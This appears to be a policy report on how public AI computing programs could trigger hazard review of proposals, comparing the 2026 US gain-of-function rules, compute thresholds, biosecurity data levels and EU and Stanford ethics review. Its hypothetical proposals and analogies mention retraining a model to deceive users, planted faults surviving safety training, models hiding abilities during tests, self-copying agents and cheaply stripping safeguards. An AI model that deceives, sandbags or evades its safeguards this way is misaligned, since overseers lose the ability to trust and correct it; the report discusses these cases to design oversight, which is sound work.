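Potential dangerous gain-of-function projects go on to a single independent review body for the whole government. Its members should cover fields from microbiology and biosafety to ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement, and it should normally make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases. It can also audit up to a quarter of the negative attestations each year. This addresses the main weakness of the 2017 framework, because the body may now check a researcher's or funder's decision that a project needs no review.

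Researchers must keep reassessing their work after the award. If an experiment unexpectedly begins to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify their institution and funder within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Funders must also state in each award that compliance is material to payment, wording that comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain federal money through false statements.

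The government has been slow to put this into practice. The review body was due in October 2026, but by early December ASPR had said only that a federally funded research center would administer it and that details would come "at a later date." NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the body and the agencies' guidance are in place.

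Scientists disagree about whether the policy will clarify the rules. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents it as replacing several complex and subjective standards with a single clear one. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will complicate the rules. One supporter, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it will discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

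Experience with the 2024 policy suggests that the complaints about wording deserve attention. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers to discuss how they would apply it. The participants broadly supported the policy's aims and worked with such rules in their jobs, yet they found key terms undefined and expected institutions to interpret its text differently. They asked for practical examples and more precise definitions, which AI researchers would need even more because most have never dealt with a biosafety office.

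### Projects without a laboratory

The policy applies to any proposal that includes plans to make or modify a biological agent if the result would meet either gain-of-function definition, even if the design came from a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved.

A research team could therefore train a model on viral genomes, use it to design a more transmissible virus and save the sequence without breaking the policy. The passage lifts only the ban, not the duty to check the project. The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and universities that receive federal life-science funds must assess all such research, whoever pays for it. But both gain-of-function categories require research "with a biological agent," and the definition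 of an agent covers microbes, infectious material, toxins and their components, so a sequence in a file does not qualify. The university would probably find no agent and end its review there.

The distinction produces odd results. Under the policy, harmful consequences can include an "information hazard," meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous. A laboratory that finds mutations that help a virus spread must therefore consider what could happen if others learned of them, but the policy places no such duty on a team that predicts the same mutations with a model. The prediction would be less reliable, though, without an experiment to confirm it.

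The policy may or may not apply to the allocator itself. It covers agencies that "conduct, fund, or support" life-science research, which could include NSF when it allocates computing time. However, it defines an award as the provision of funds, and GPU-hours are not money. Even if NSF collected attestations with NAIRR proposals, a purely computational team could truthfully answer no. The US rules apply to AIRR's users only if they also seek or receive US federal funds.

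The table applies the policy to five kinds of applicant.

| What the applicant plans | What the policy does | What remains for the allocator |
|---|---|---|
| Train a biological model, publish it and make nothing | Does not prohibit it or send it to the review body | Any check on the model or its release |
| Train a model, then make one of its designs under the same proposal | Applies if the design could meet either gain-of-function definition | Making sure the computing does not run ahead of the review |
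| Train a model that another laboratory later uses with federal money | Applies to the second laboratory's proposal | The model, which may already be public |
| Train a model that a privately funded laboratory later uses | Urges the laboratory to adopt similar checks if its institution receives no federal funds | The model, since nobody else may have to review the work |
| Do computational work with a foreign entity of concern | Bans federal funding | Checking partners against the government's list |

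The case in the second row would be easy to mishandle. A team might ask NIH to pay for its laboratory work and NAIRR for computing time, and get the computing time first. NAIRR's reviewers would see a modeling project, and the review body wouldn't see the laboratory plan until months later, after the team had trained the model and perhaps shared it. An allocator could prevent this by asking whether the applicant or a collaborator plans to make anything the model designs and, if so, waiting for the review body to finish before granting computing time.

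### Why the government left computation out

The main argument for the exemption is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a National Academies study of AI in the life sciences, made this case at a 2025 workshop recorded in the Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). In her view, designs are hypotheses that become a concern only when someone turns them into physical material. Researchers must filter them and test them in a laboratory, and most fail. The same tools help scientists design vaccines and antibodies, so a broad restriction would slow the defense against disease. Stuart believed the benefits outweighed the risks, partly because the data needed to design something as complex as a highly transmissible virus did not exist.

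Other speakers were less comfortable waiting for the laboratory stage. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory argued that serious threats might come "from code" instead of from nature. Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center pointed out that a design tool can be useful without being fully accurate, and that language models were already helping people with laboratory work as well as design. Stuart agreed that good filtering matters more than good design, because it leaves fewer candidates to test. A model that ranks candidates well could therefore remove some of the laboratory difficulty that the exemption relies on. These judgments date from 2025, and AI has improved considerably since.

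The exemption also relies on somebody catching dangerous designs before anyone makes them, and companies that make DNA to order are an obvious place to do that. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other technology leaders and scientists asked Congress to require screening of those orders. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. An unreviewed model is a bigger concern if screening is patchy.

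The 2024 policy had not settled the question either. Alex John London, a co-chair of the National Academies workshop, cited it as one context in which people had seen a need for voluntary guidance on computational biology. The 2026 policy instead requires OSTP to convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. The policy gives the group no role in reviewing individual projects and no deadline for recommending new rules.

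The workshop mainly discussed how researchers should share finished work, but many participants thought earlier decisions also mattered, including whether to fund a project and whether anyone assessed its risks at the proposal stage. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug discovery company, described a case that shows why. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues used public data and an AI model built to find medicines to design molecules similar to known toxins, including the nerve agent VX. Ekins had no training in dual-use research and had not assessed the risks. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he told the workshop. After the team described the exercise in a scientific article, people asked him for help designing chemical weapons, and he refused.

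The July 2026 policy would not have covered Ekins's project, because the work was computational and VX is a synthetic chemical, not a biological agent. A short question on an application for computing time might have caught it, if Ekins had needed a public machine. He has said he probably would not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences, so asking him to consider them early could well have changed what he did.

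The other rules now in preparation also seem unlikely to fill the gap. NSF's draft grant rules would replace its dual-use requirements with requirements on dangerous gain-of-function research. These focus on infectious agents and toxins, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies and procedures*. NIH (2026) has proposed a biosafety policy for biomedical research "in laboratory settings." Both proposals make sense for biosafety, but neither gives NAIRR a rule for a biological model, let alone for a chatbot trained to deceive.

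### What AI programs could borrow

The list of seven outcomes is the most useful part of the policy to copy. Several have rough counterparts in AI research. A planted fault that survives safety training is a little like a pathogen that resists treatment, a model that hides its abilities during testing is like a pathogen that evades detection, and an AI agent that can copy itself to other computers is like a pathogen that spreads more easily. An allocator could write its own list and, like the government, add a second condition about serious harm, so that a toy model with a harmless planted fault doesn't need the same review as a capable hacking agent. It would also need to publish examples of projects that would and wouldn't need this review.

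Early review also suits computer-only work. A researcher who must answer a hazard question before applying can still easily change the design, such as by using a smaller model or leaving some material out of the training data. The duty to stop and report is just as relevant, because training can produce abilities that nobody predicted. If the virology team's model turned out far more helpful than expected, the team should tell someone before continuing, but no allocator's published rules clearly require this.

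AI programs could also divide responsibility much as the biosecurity policy does. The researcher knows the project best but wants it to go ahead, so the policy adds a certifying official, a funder's check and random audits. Another reason for these extra layers is that, according to research cited by Gillum and colleagues, lead scientists with high status in their institutions often resist safety requirements. On a public computing system, the duties could fall to the researcher, the university, the allocator and the host facility. The facility can compare the jobs that run with the plan that reviewers approved, whereas biology funders have no equivalent way to observe laboratory work.

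An allocator would do better to adapt the policy's middle category, in which a project can proceed after review, than to copy its ban. The policy requires a plan to reduce risk to ensure that the researcher never performs dangerous gain-of-function research, but much AI safety research has to produce a hazardous artifact in order to study it. Reviewers should therefore be able to approve hazardous results under suitable controls.

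A list of models would work even less well for AI than lists of agents did for biology. Anthrax is the same organism in every laboratory, but retraining can change what a copy of a model can do, so reviewers would learn little from its name. New open-weight models also appear too often for a committee to keep up. A list could still help as a quick prompt for reviewers, provided they didn't treat an unlisted model as safe.

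Physical containment has no close equivalent for a model. High-security laboratories use sealed rooms, filtered air and protective clothing to keep a pathogen in, and someone who steals a sample still needs the skill and equipment to keep it alive. A model's weights are a file that a user with read permission may be able to copy in minutes at almost no cost, and the copy can run on rented chips. The policy's references to strict cybersecurity and limits on transferring technology are therefore more useful to a host facility than its laboratory rules.

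In one respect, a stolen biological AI model is less dangerous than an escaped virus, which can spread from person to person without anyone wanting it to. The model does nothing until somebody runs it and acts on the output, which can leave time to respond.

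## Deciding which proposals need hazard review

Hazard review takes time from people who understand both AI and the harm in question, and most applicants for public computing plan nothing that needs it. An allocator therefore needs a trigger, a quick test that picks out the proposals someone should examine more closely. The trigger can depend on the size of the request, the content of the work or the risks the applicant declares. These tests would give very different results for the following three invented proposals.

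- Proposal A would retrain an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of text, so that it deceives users in certain situations and the team can test ways of detecting this.
- Proposal B would use 300,000 GPU-hours to train a biological model on genetic and protein data, including data from viruses.
- Proposal C would spend 2,000 GPU-hours on automated red-teaming of an open-weight model.

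### The size of the request

Heim and Anderljung (2022), in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, proposed that NAIRR require more of researchers with larger awards. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, and were writing to the task force then designing the program. A team with a small award would describe its plans and sign a code of conduct, and NAIRR would spot-check whether the team was using the machine as described. A team with a large award would follow the risk management framework that NIST, the US standards agency, was then drafting. It would also go through an extended review and accept policies on how it published and used the model. NAIRR could require an outside audit, or let a few dozen researchers try the model first and pay them for any flaws they found.

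Heim and Anderljung argued for using computation as a proxy because models tend to perform better when developers train them with more of it, and a more capable model has more uses, both good and bad. Data matters too, but there is no agreed measure of its quality. They also doubted that reviewers could rely on a project's stated purpose, because people can turn a model built for one use to another, and they cited Ekins's toxin exercise as an example.

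They suggested starting from an unspecified fraction of the computation used in the final training run of leading models. The threshold would vary by field, since the best protein-folding models needed far less computation than the best language models. They also thought NAIRR could set stricter rules for high-risk areas such as health care, so they did not intend size to be the only test.

In 2023 the two joined Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues in recommending the same approach for AIRR in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. The government's review had given the risks of large-scale AI one short paragraph and no recommendations. Under the response's proposal, researchers who wanted large amounts of computing would have to show that they would use it responsibly or let outsiders examine their systems. The response argued that computing hardware is easier to govern than data,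 algorithms or talent because it is centralized, easy to measure and hard to duplicate, and that rules for the largest projects would not affect most AI research.

These advantages are especially strong for an allocator. Applicants already have to state how many GPU-hours they want, and the machine records how many they use, so a size trigger needs no extra paperwork and is hard to cheat. However, it can miss hazardous projects, because some of them use very little compute.

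A modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second on a well-run job, slightly more than Nagar and Eaves's estimate implies. That is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. Proposal A needs 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. This is a third of one GPU-hour. The largest award on AIRR's Gateway route would cover 30,000 such runs.

The US government's short-lived reporting threshold for biological models is a useful comparison. Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register in November 2023, required developers to report certain models to the Commerce Department. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP if they were trained mainly on biological sequences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial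 Intelligence* notes that a later order rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

| | GPU-hours | Approximate FLOP | Compared with 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A, one training run | 1/3 | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1/200,000 |
| Proposal C | 2,000 | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 3 percent |
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 14 percent |
| The former biological threshold | 69,000 | 10²³ | Equal |
| Proposal B | 300,000 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 4.3 times |

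Proposal B would exceed the threshold even if the team spent only a quarter of its hours on the final training run. Proposal C would fall well below it, and the table overstates its size because red-teaming mostly runs a model that somebody else trained. A rule that counted only training would therefore count almost none of Proposal C's hours.

Proposal A needs so little computation because it starts from an existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says retraining typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the original model, and proposal A would use far less than that. If the developer trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, the team would be adding one millionth as many. The paper also quotes the AI researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk."

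Heim and Anderljung knew that research on existing models was cheap, estimating that a study of anti-Muslim bias in the language model GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of computing. But they expected developers to keep their best models on their own servers, where the developers could watch for misuse, and they wanted NAIRR to host models the same way. Many developers have instead released models for anyone to download. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected test scores for more than 5,000 of them and found that the model size needed to reach one middling score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned some of these models to the tests, so the real improvement could be smaller.

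*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. An allocator that relied on size would be assuming that small projects are not dangerous, even when, like proposal A, they aim to make a model worse.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. Puri, who works at the research organization RAND, estimated the computing that criminals would need for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older-generation chips, which cost a few thousand dollars secondhand, would be more than enough for any of them. Puri also measured ordinary tasks, including predicting protein structures and transcribing phone calls, and each needed more computing than any of the campaigns. Puri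 studied crimes rather than research projects, and accepts that small models may not yet be good enough to carry them out. But an allocator would face the same overlap, because a threshold low enough to catch proposal A would also catch every other applicant.

Advocates of governing AI through computing power mostly accept this limit. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the approach can miss narrow models that are dangerous but need little computation. They still recommend excluding small-scale computing from such rules. Their advice suits a national regulator, which would otherwise have to watch every university laboratory. But an allocator already reads each proposal, so it can ask the researchers on a small project what they intend to do.

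### The content of the work

Biologists have gone furthest in sorting projects by content. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data used to train biological models. A dataset's level depends on what a model could learn from it. The levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

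| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits of virus families that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect and how well they survive in the environment | As level 1, for users with verified identities |
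| 3 | How viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants from potential pandemic families more dangerous than known natural strains | Advance screening of users and the closest monitoring |

Experiments on two biological models give this approach some support, because the training data affected what the models could do. The developers of ESM3, which generates proteins, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. The developers of Evo 2, which was trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on tasks about human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's coauthors later retrained Evo 2 on human viruses, and its predictions about other human viruses improved. The retraining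 took relatively little compute and recovered some of the capability the developers had tried to leave out.

The levels also depend on an assumption that researchers have not fully tested. Bloomfield and colleagues place laboratory measurements of what a virus does above genetic sequences, because they think a model would have difficulty predicting a virus's behavior from its sequence alone. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness this way. If larger models do it well, much of the level 1 data would belong at a higher level.

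The definitions of levels 1 to 4 also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize older biosecurity rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated," but they use the same phrase in these definitions. They want an independent board to replace the definitions with specific lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Researchers would then classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would check the result. The five levels also lack the endorsement of the more than 100 researchers who signed an earlier call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, which included a system of data controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, the companion article in Science, presents its restrictions as an expansion of that call.

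Access controls could also slow research in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, raises this concern while praising the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The concern is weaker for an allocator that uses the levels only to choose which proposals to review, since no one would lose access to data. An urgent project might still wait for a reviewer, so the allocator would need a way to review it first.

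The controls would apply only to newly created data, so the team behind proposal B could probably still download most of its virus data from public archives. But the levels would help a reviewer ask better questions. Sequences from viruses that infect only bacteria would be level 0, sequences from animal viruses would be level 1, and measurements of how human viruses escape immunity would be level 3. A reviewer would therefore need more detail from an applicant who wrote only "virus data".

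Data levels can't do the whole job, even in biology. The virology team would probably be at level 0, because scientific articles are not among the listed data types. Proposals A and C contain no biological data at all. An allocator therefore needs questions about what a project will do as well as what data it will use. A short form could ask:

1. Will you deliberately give a model a harmful trait, such as deceiving users or hiding what it can do?
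2. Will you weaken or get around a model's safeguards, or collect methods for doing so?
3. Will you measure or increase a model's ability to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or computer attacks?
4. Will you train a model on information about viruses that infect people, animals or plants, or about other dangerous pathogens or toxins?
5. Will an AI agent have access to the internet or to other people's files while it runs?
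6. Do you or a collaborator plan to make anything that the model designs?

Each answer is a fact that the applicant should know and a reviewer can usually check against the research plan. Applicants don't have to predict whether somebody will misuse the results, a requirement that caused problems with the biosecurity rules. The virology team would answer yes to the third and fourth questions.

The questions are broad, so they will flag some harmless work. A team studying a common tomato disease would have to answer yes to the fourth, and a team testing whether a tutoring chatbot can be made to swear would answer yes to the second. A reviewer could clear both projects in a few minutes by asking whether anything they produced could cause serious harm. The allocator could narrow a question that kept flagging harmless projects, and should add new questions as the research changes.

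### The applicant's declaration

Screening takes the least effort when applicants answer the questions themselves. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research funding program, uses this approach at scale. Its applicants first complete the Ethics Issues Table, a set of yes-or-no questions in the online application. According to the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026), the table covers nine subjects, including human participants, animals, personal data and AI. It also covers the potential misuse of results, which can arise in any of the nine. An applicant who answers yes to any question must write a self-assessment that describes the issue and explains how the team will deal with it.

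The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) gives applicants two questions for spotting potential misuse. The first is whether the project's materials, methods, technologies or knowledge could harm people, animals or the environment if someone modified or enhanced them. The second is whether they could be used for an unintended purpose and, if so, whether that use would be unethical. A team that sees a risk must assess it and explain how it will prevent misuse, perhaps by using dummy data or publishing only part of the results.

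These questions are broad, but applicants have to imagine possible uses to answer them, whereas they can answer the six questions above with facts. Almost any technology could serve another purpose, so a literal-minded applicant would always answer yes and a trusting one would usually answer no. The AI part of the form is more specific in places. It mentions "covert or deceptive AI," which fits proposal A, but the examples listed with it, such as addictive systems and lifelike robots, suggest that the Commission was thinking of products that people would use.

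Weapons and terrorism risks are reviewed separately. In *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, a presentation for the Commission, Fernandez-Ranada (2026) explains that a security screening covers knowledge that criminals or terrorists could adapt, while ethics experts handle other misuse, such as surveillance that threatens civil liberties. The *Guidance note — potential misuse of research* (2024) tells applicants to complete the security table, the ethics table or both. Proposal B could belong in either table, so its team might reasonably be unsure where to mention the virus data. A single hazard form would avoid this confusion.

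The European Commission supplements the applicant's answers with an expert review. According to its *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), two ethics experts read each shortlisted proposal in full after scientific reviewers have scored it. They skip proposals that an earlier check has cleared. They also skip those involving human embryos or embryonic stem cells, which go straight to a more detailed assessment. The experts can clear a project, attach conditions such as an independent ethics adviser, or send it on for assessment if it raises serious or complex issues. The Ljubljana guide gives potential misuse as an example of such an issue.

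At least four outside experts carry out the assessment before the Commission signs the grant. They can clear the project, ask for more information or write requirements into the grant agreement. They can refuse clearance only after a second assessment. The Commission may check on the project later, and the team must report any substantial new ethics issue.

Scientific reviewers for Horizon Europe must also answer for themselves whether the proposed work uses or develops AI, according to *Horizon Europe ethics general*, another Commission presentation (Karatzas 2022). NAIRR could do something similar with little extra work. Its peer reviewers could answer the six trigger questions without seeing the applicant's answers, and NAIRR would then send any proposal with conflicting answers to someone with relevant expertise.

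There is good evidence that applicants miss many of the ethics issues in their own proposals. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, studied 4,936 proposals to Horizon Europe's predecessor that experts had cleared only with conditions. The applicants had identified 8,002 ethics issues and the experts found 18,283, or 2.3 times as many. In the physical sciences and engineering, a group that includes computer science, the experts found 3.3 times as many. Applicants were better at recognizing familiar issues, such as research on people or animals. The number of issues they identified per proposal did not increase between 2016 and 2019.

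The study probably overstates the typical gap because it left out proposals that the experts had cleared without conditions, including those that addressed every issue properly. It also treats the experts' judgment as correct, although they may sometimes have flagged trivial matters. Misuse came up so rarely that the overall ratio is weak evidence about it.

*Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals* (De Waele, Wizel and colleagues, 2021) gives figures on misuse from one large fellowship and training scheme. Its yearly counts for 2014 to 2020 add up to 259 declarations of potential misuse by applicants in 79,067 proposals, or about one in every 305. Experts flagged potential misuse 195 times in the 14,725 proposals they screened, or about once in every 76. The two groups differ because experts saw only proposals that had scored well, and ambitious projects may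 carry more risk. Even so, greater risk among the better proposals is unlikely to account for the whole fourfold difference.

Neither study shows why applicants did not flag these issues. Some presumably did not recognize them, and training or clearer questions would help. Others may have expected that answering yes would cause delay. The Commission reduces the incentive to stay silent by keeping the declaration out of the scientific score. An allocator should promise to do the same, and applicants would be more likely to believe that promise if they could see that most flagged projects went ahead.

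### Sorting the three proposals

| Proposal | Size trigger at 10²³ FLOP | The six content questions | Declaration with a general question on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: small retraining run to make a deceptive model | Misses it | Flag it under question 1 | Probably flags it, since deception is the stated aim |
| B: large biological model with virus data | Flags it | Flag it under question 4 | Could easily miss it |
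| C: automated red-teaming | Misses it | Flag it under question 2 | Depends on whether the team thinks defensive work counts |

The size trigger correctly flags proposal B, but partly by luck. It would also flag a model of the same size trained only on wheat genomes, and it would miss a model trained on the same viruses with 60,000 GPU-hours. By its measure, proposal C is about 6,000 times as large as one run of proposal A, but that ratio is no evidence of which would leave behind the more harmful artifact.

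A system of declarations is most likely to miss proposal B. Its applicants would probably think of it as medical research, and the viruses might be a small part of a large dataset. Proposal A's applicants could hardly overlook the deception, but they might still answer no to a general question about misuse because they don't intend anybody outside the laboratory to use the model. They would be less likely to answer no to a plain question about what they are building.

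The content questions flag all three proposals, though some of those flags might be needless. If proposal A's model only gives a silly false answer when the prompt contains a code word, a reviewer should be able to clear it quickly. The same is true of proposal C if the team plans to repeat published attacks on a model whose safeguards have already been removed. A reviewer can resolve a needless flag in a short conversation with the applicant, while a missed proposal gets no hazard review at all. A trigger should therefore err toward flagging too many proposals, as long as the first look is quick.

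An allocator should use the content questions as its main trigger for hazard review and have both applicants and reviewers answer them. As a backstop, it could also look more closely at any project above about 70,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of the old biological threshold, whatever the answers, because large training runs can produce abilities that the team did not plan for. Few academic projects are that large. The allocator should add up a team's related awards before applying the limit.

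Reviewers can make the same mistakes as applicants, so the allocator should also examine a random sample of proposals where everyone answered no. The sample could be much smaller than the one the US biosecurity policy allows and still show whether the questions were working.

The number of proposals needing a closer look should be manageable. If reviewers had flagged projects in AIRR's initial phase at the same rate as EU experts flagged misuse, they would have flagged five or six of the 414. The true number is likely to be higher for AI programs, particularly those that invite security research, but even ten times as many would be about one project in eight.

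The allocator should ask the questions again whenever a team requests more time or changes its plan. For example, the team behind proposal C might start by testing a model's safeguards and later decide to retrain the model to remove them, which would take less than a GPU-hour and require no new application.

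## Who should carry out the review, and how quickly

Once the six questions have flagged a proposal, someone has to read it closely and decide whether the project can go ahead. Neither allocators' peer reviewers nor the boards that protect study participants at most universities are well placed to judge harm to the public, though using these existing reviewers would be cheapest.

### Why the existing reviewers are a poor fit

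Peer reviewers can answer the six questions, but somebody else should deal with the proposals they flag. An allocator picks peer reviewers for their knowledge of the applicant's field. A specialist in language models could tell whether the virology team's training run would work, but might not know how much the finished model would help someone grow a virus. Many scientists have also had little practice with such questions. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with 16 researchers who won AI grants at Stanford. Nearly all of them had never been through a structured ethics review other than the university's own new one, and only three mentioned ethical issues beyond those that a human-subjects board covers. Allocators recruit their peer reviewers from much the same population.

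Under US federal rules, human-subjects boards are supposed to ignore "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." This excludes most of what matters in hazard review, though the rule is reasonable for medicine, where a board that had to consider every future use of a study's findings might never approve anything. Many boards, including Stanford's, also decline to review research on an algorithm because it has no human subject. If the virology team asked students to plan an experiment with the model's help, a board would check that the students had consented and that the team would protect their data, but not who could copy the model.

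A university could widen its board's remit, as some German universities have done. These boards' application forms still concentrate on the welfare of participants, according to *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), a report for Germany's main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina. The University of Mannheim's board calls in two extra members with relevant expertise for security cases, which is probably more realistic than expecting the regular members to learn a new subject.

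### Stanford's review as a condition of funding

Stanford set up a separate panel in 2020. Its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds research across the university, agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed an Ethics and Society Review.

Applicants submit their proposal with a statement, which is about a page long for a small grant. In it, they describe the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other parts of the world, and explain what they will do about those risks. At first, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organizers began asking for specific design decisions that would reduce each risk.

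HAI first reviews the proposals for scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. Applicants see the comments but not the scores or the panelists' names. Some applicants then have to reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, recommends against funding. HAI makes the final decision.

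In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked the applicants to reply on all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and three of those ten went through more than one further round. The panel eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised at least one issue the applicants had not mentioned.

| Issue | Small projects where applicants raised it | Small projects where panelists added it |
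|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for a human-subjects board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Dual use came up often, but the panel did not always pursue it in depth. One team planned AI models to interpret remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, and acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. The researchers argued that such governments could already collect the data for their own models, so the marginal risk was small. The panelists objected that this argument assumed something about what malicious users would prefer, and that naming the danger did nothing to prevent it, but they did not ask the team to reply. Another team, which was developing a stress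 sensor for workplaces, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. That might influence other developers, but it would not stop an employer from misusing the sensor.

Researchers mostly liked the process. Of the 26 who answered a survey, 15 said the process had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although more than a third of those the panel had not asked to reply would do so only if HAI required it. Twenty agreed that the panel should be able to reject proposals, and one disagreed. In the interviews, four people named a specific change they had made, and one team had reorganized its research around privacy. Others wanted more help. They had received lists of possible problems with no indication of which were serious, and one engineer described the last round of questions as busy work.

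These results are encouraging but don't show that the review prevented harm. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand. Researchers on a third of the small projects did not answer the survey, and a few of those interviewed had applied partly because of the review. Nobody has tested whether two panels would raise the same concerns about the same proposal.

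By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) told NSF that 61 percent of the institute's projects carried a risk of deliberate misuse. Only bias was more common, at 80 percent. The misuse category is broad enough to include an insurer using a cancer test to deny claims, so these figures don't mean that most AI projects need a weapons specialist. An allocator that used such a broad category to trigger full hazard review would soon overwhelm its reviewers.

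A later case was much closer to the work that concerns an allocator. Researchers who planned to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic read the sample risks in the application template and realized that their tool could help someone design a poison. They offered to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel wanted stronger measures because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The panel then began developing a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. A panel of generalists had recognized the hazard, but neither it nor the researchers already knew how to address it.

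Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a blog post by a member of an expert panel invited by the NAIRR task force, suggested making a successful ethics review a condition of access and named Stanford's process as a promising example. As a lighter option, it suggested requiring a statement of broader impacts without using it to choose projects. The post also recommended extra scrutiny for researchers who want to release a dataset or trained model derived from one that NAIRR hosts, because later users can combine and adapt such releases in ways the original creators did not intend.

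NAIRR would have more leverage than Stanford because it could ask the host facility to pause a project whose team had stopped following the agreed plan. Bernstein and colleagues were still arranging annual updates from funded teams when they wrote their paper.

### Review inside the funding agency

NSF, which leads NAIRR, has begun a different kind of check on its own research grants. NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a process with three branches. In two of them, analysts look for worrying appointments or sources of support, often foreign, and for anything the researchers failed to disclose. The third is an assessment of whether the research could have foreseeable consequences for national security, and it is the closest thing NSF has to hazard review.

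A team of five or six handles the third branch. It includes staff from the relevant grant program and NSF's security office, along with NSF subject experts. Security specialists from other agencies can observe and advise. If the team finds enough risk, NSF works out a plan with the researcher's institution to reduce it. In *Getting to 'Yes'* (Zhang, 2024), Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's chief research security official, gives examples of what this could include. NSF might explain its concerns to the researchers, ask them to give up money from a worrying source, or require more frequent reports so that it would notice if the work became sensitive.

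NSF began with quantum research in the 2025 fiscal year and applied the process to proposals that had passed merit review. It planned to add other important technologies in stages, and Keiser mentioned AI and biotechnology as possible additions. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* now tells researchers that NSF may examine work in critical and emerging technologies generally. NSF said it would study the burden on institutions and any delay to awards, but no results from the pilot appear to be public.

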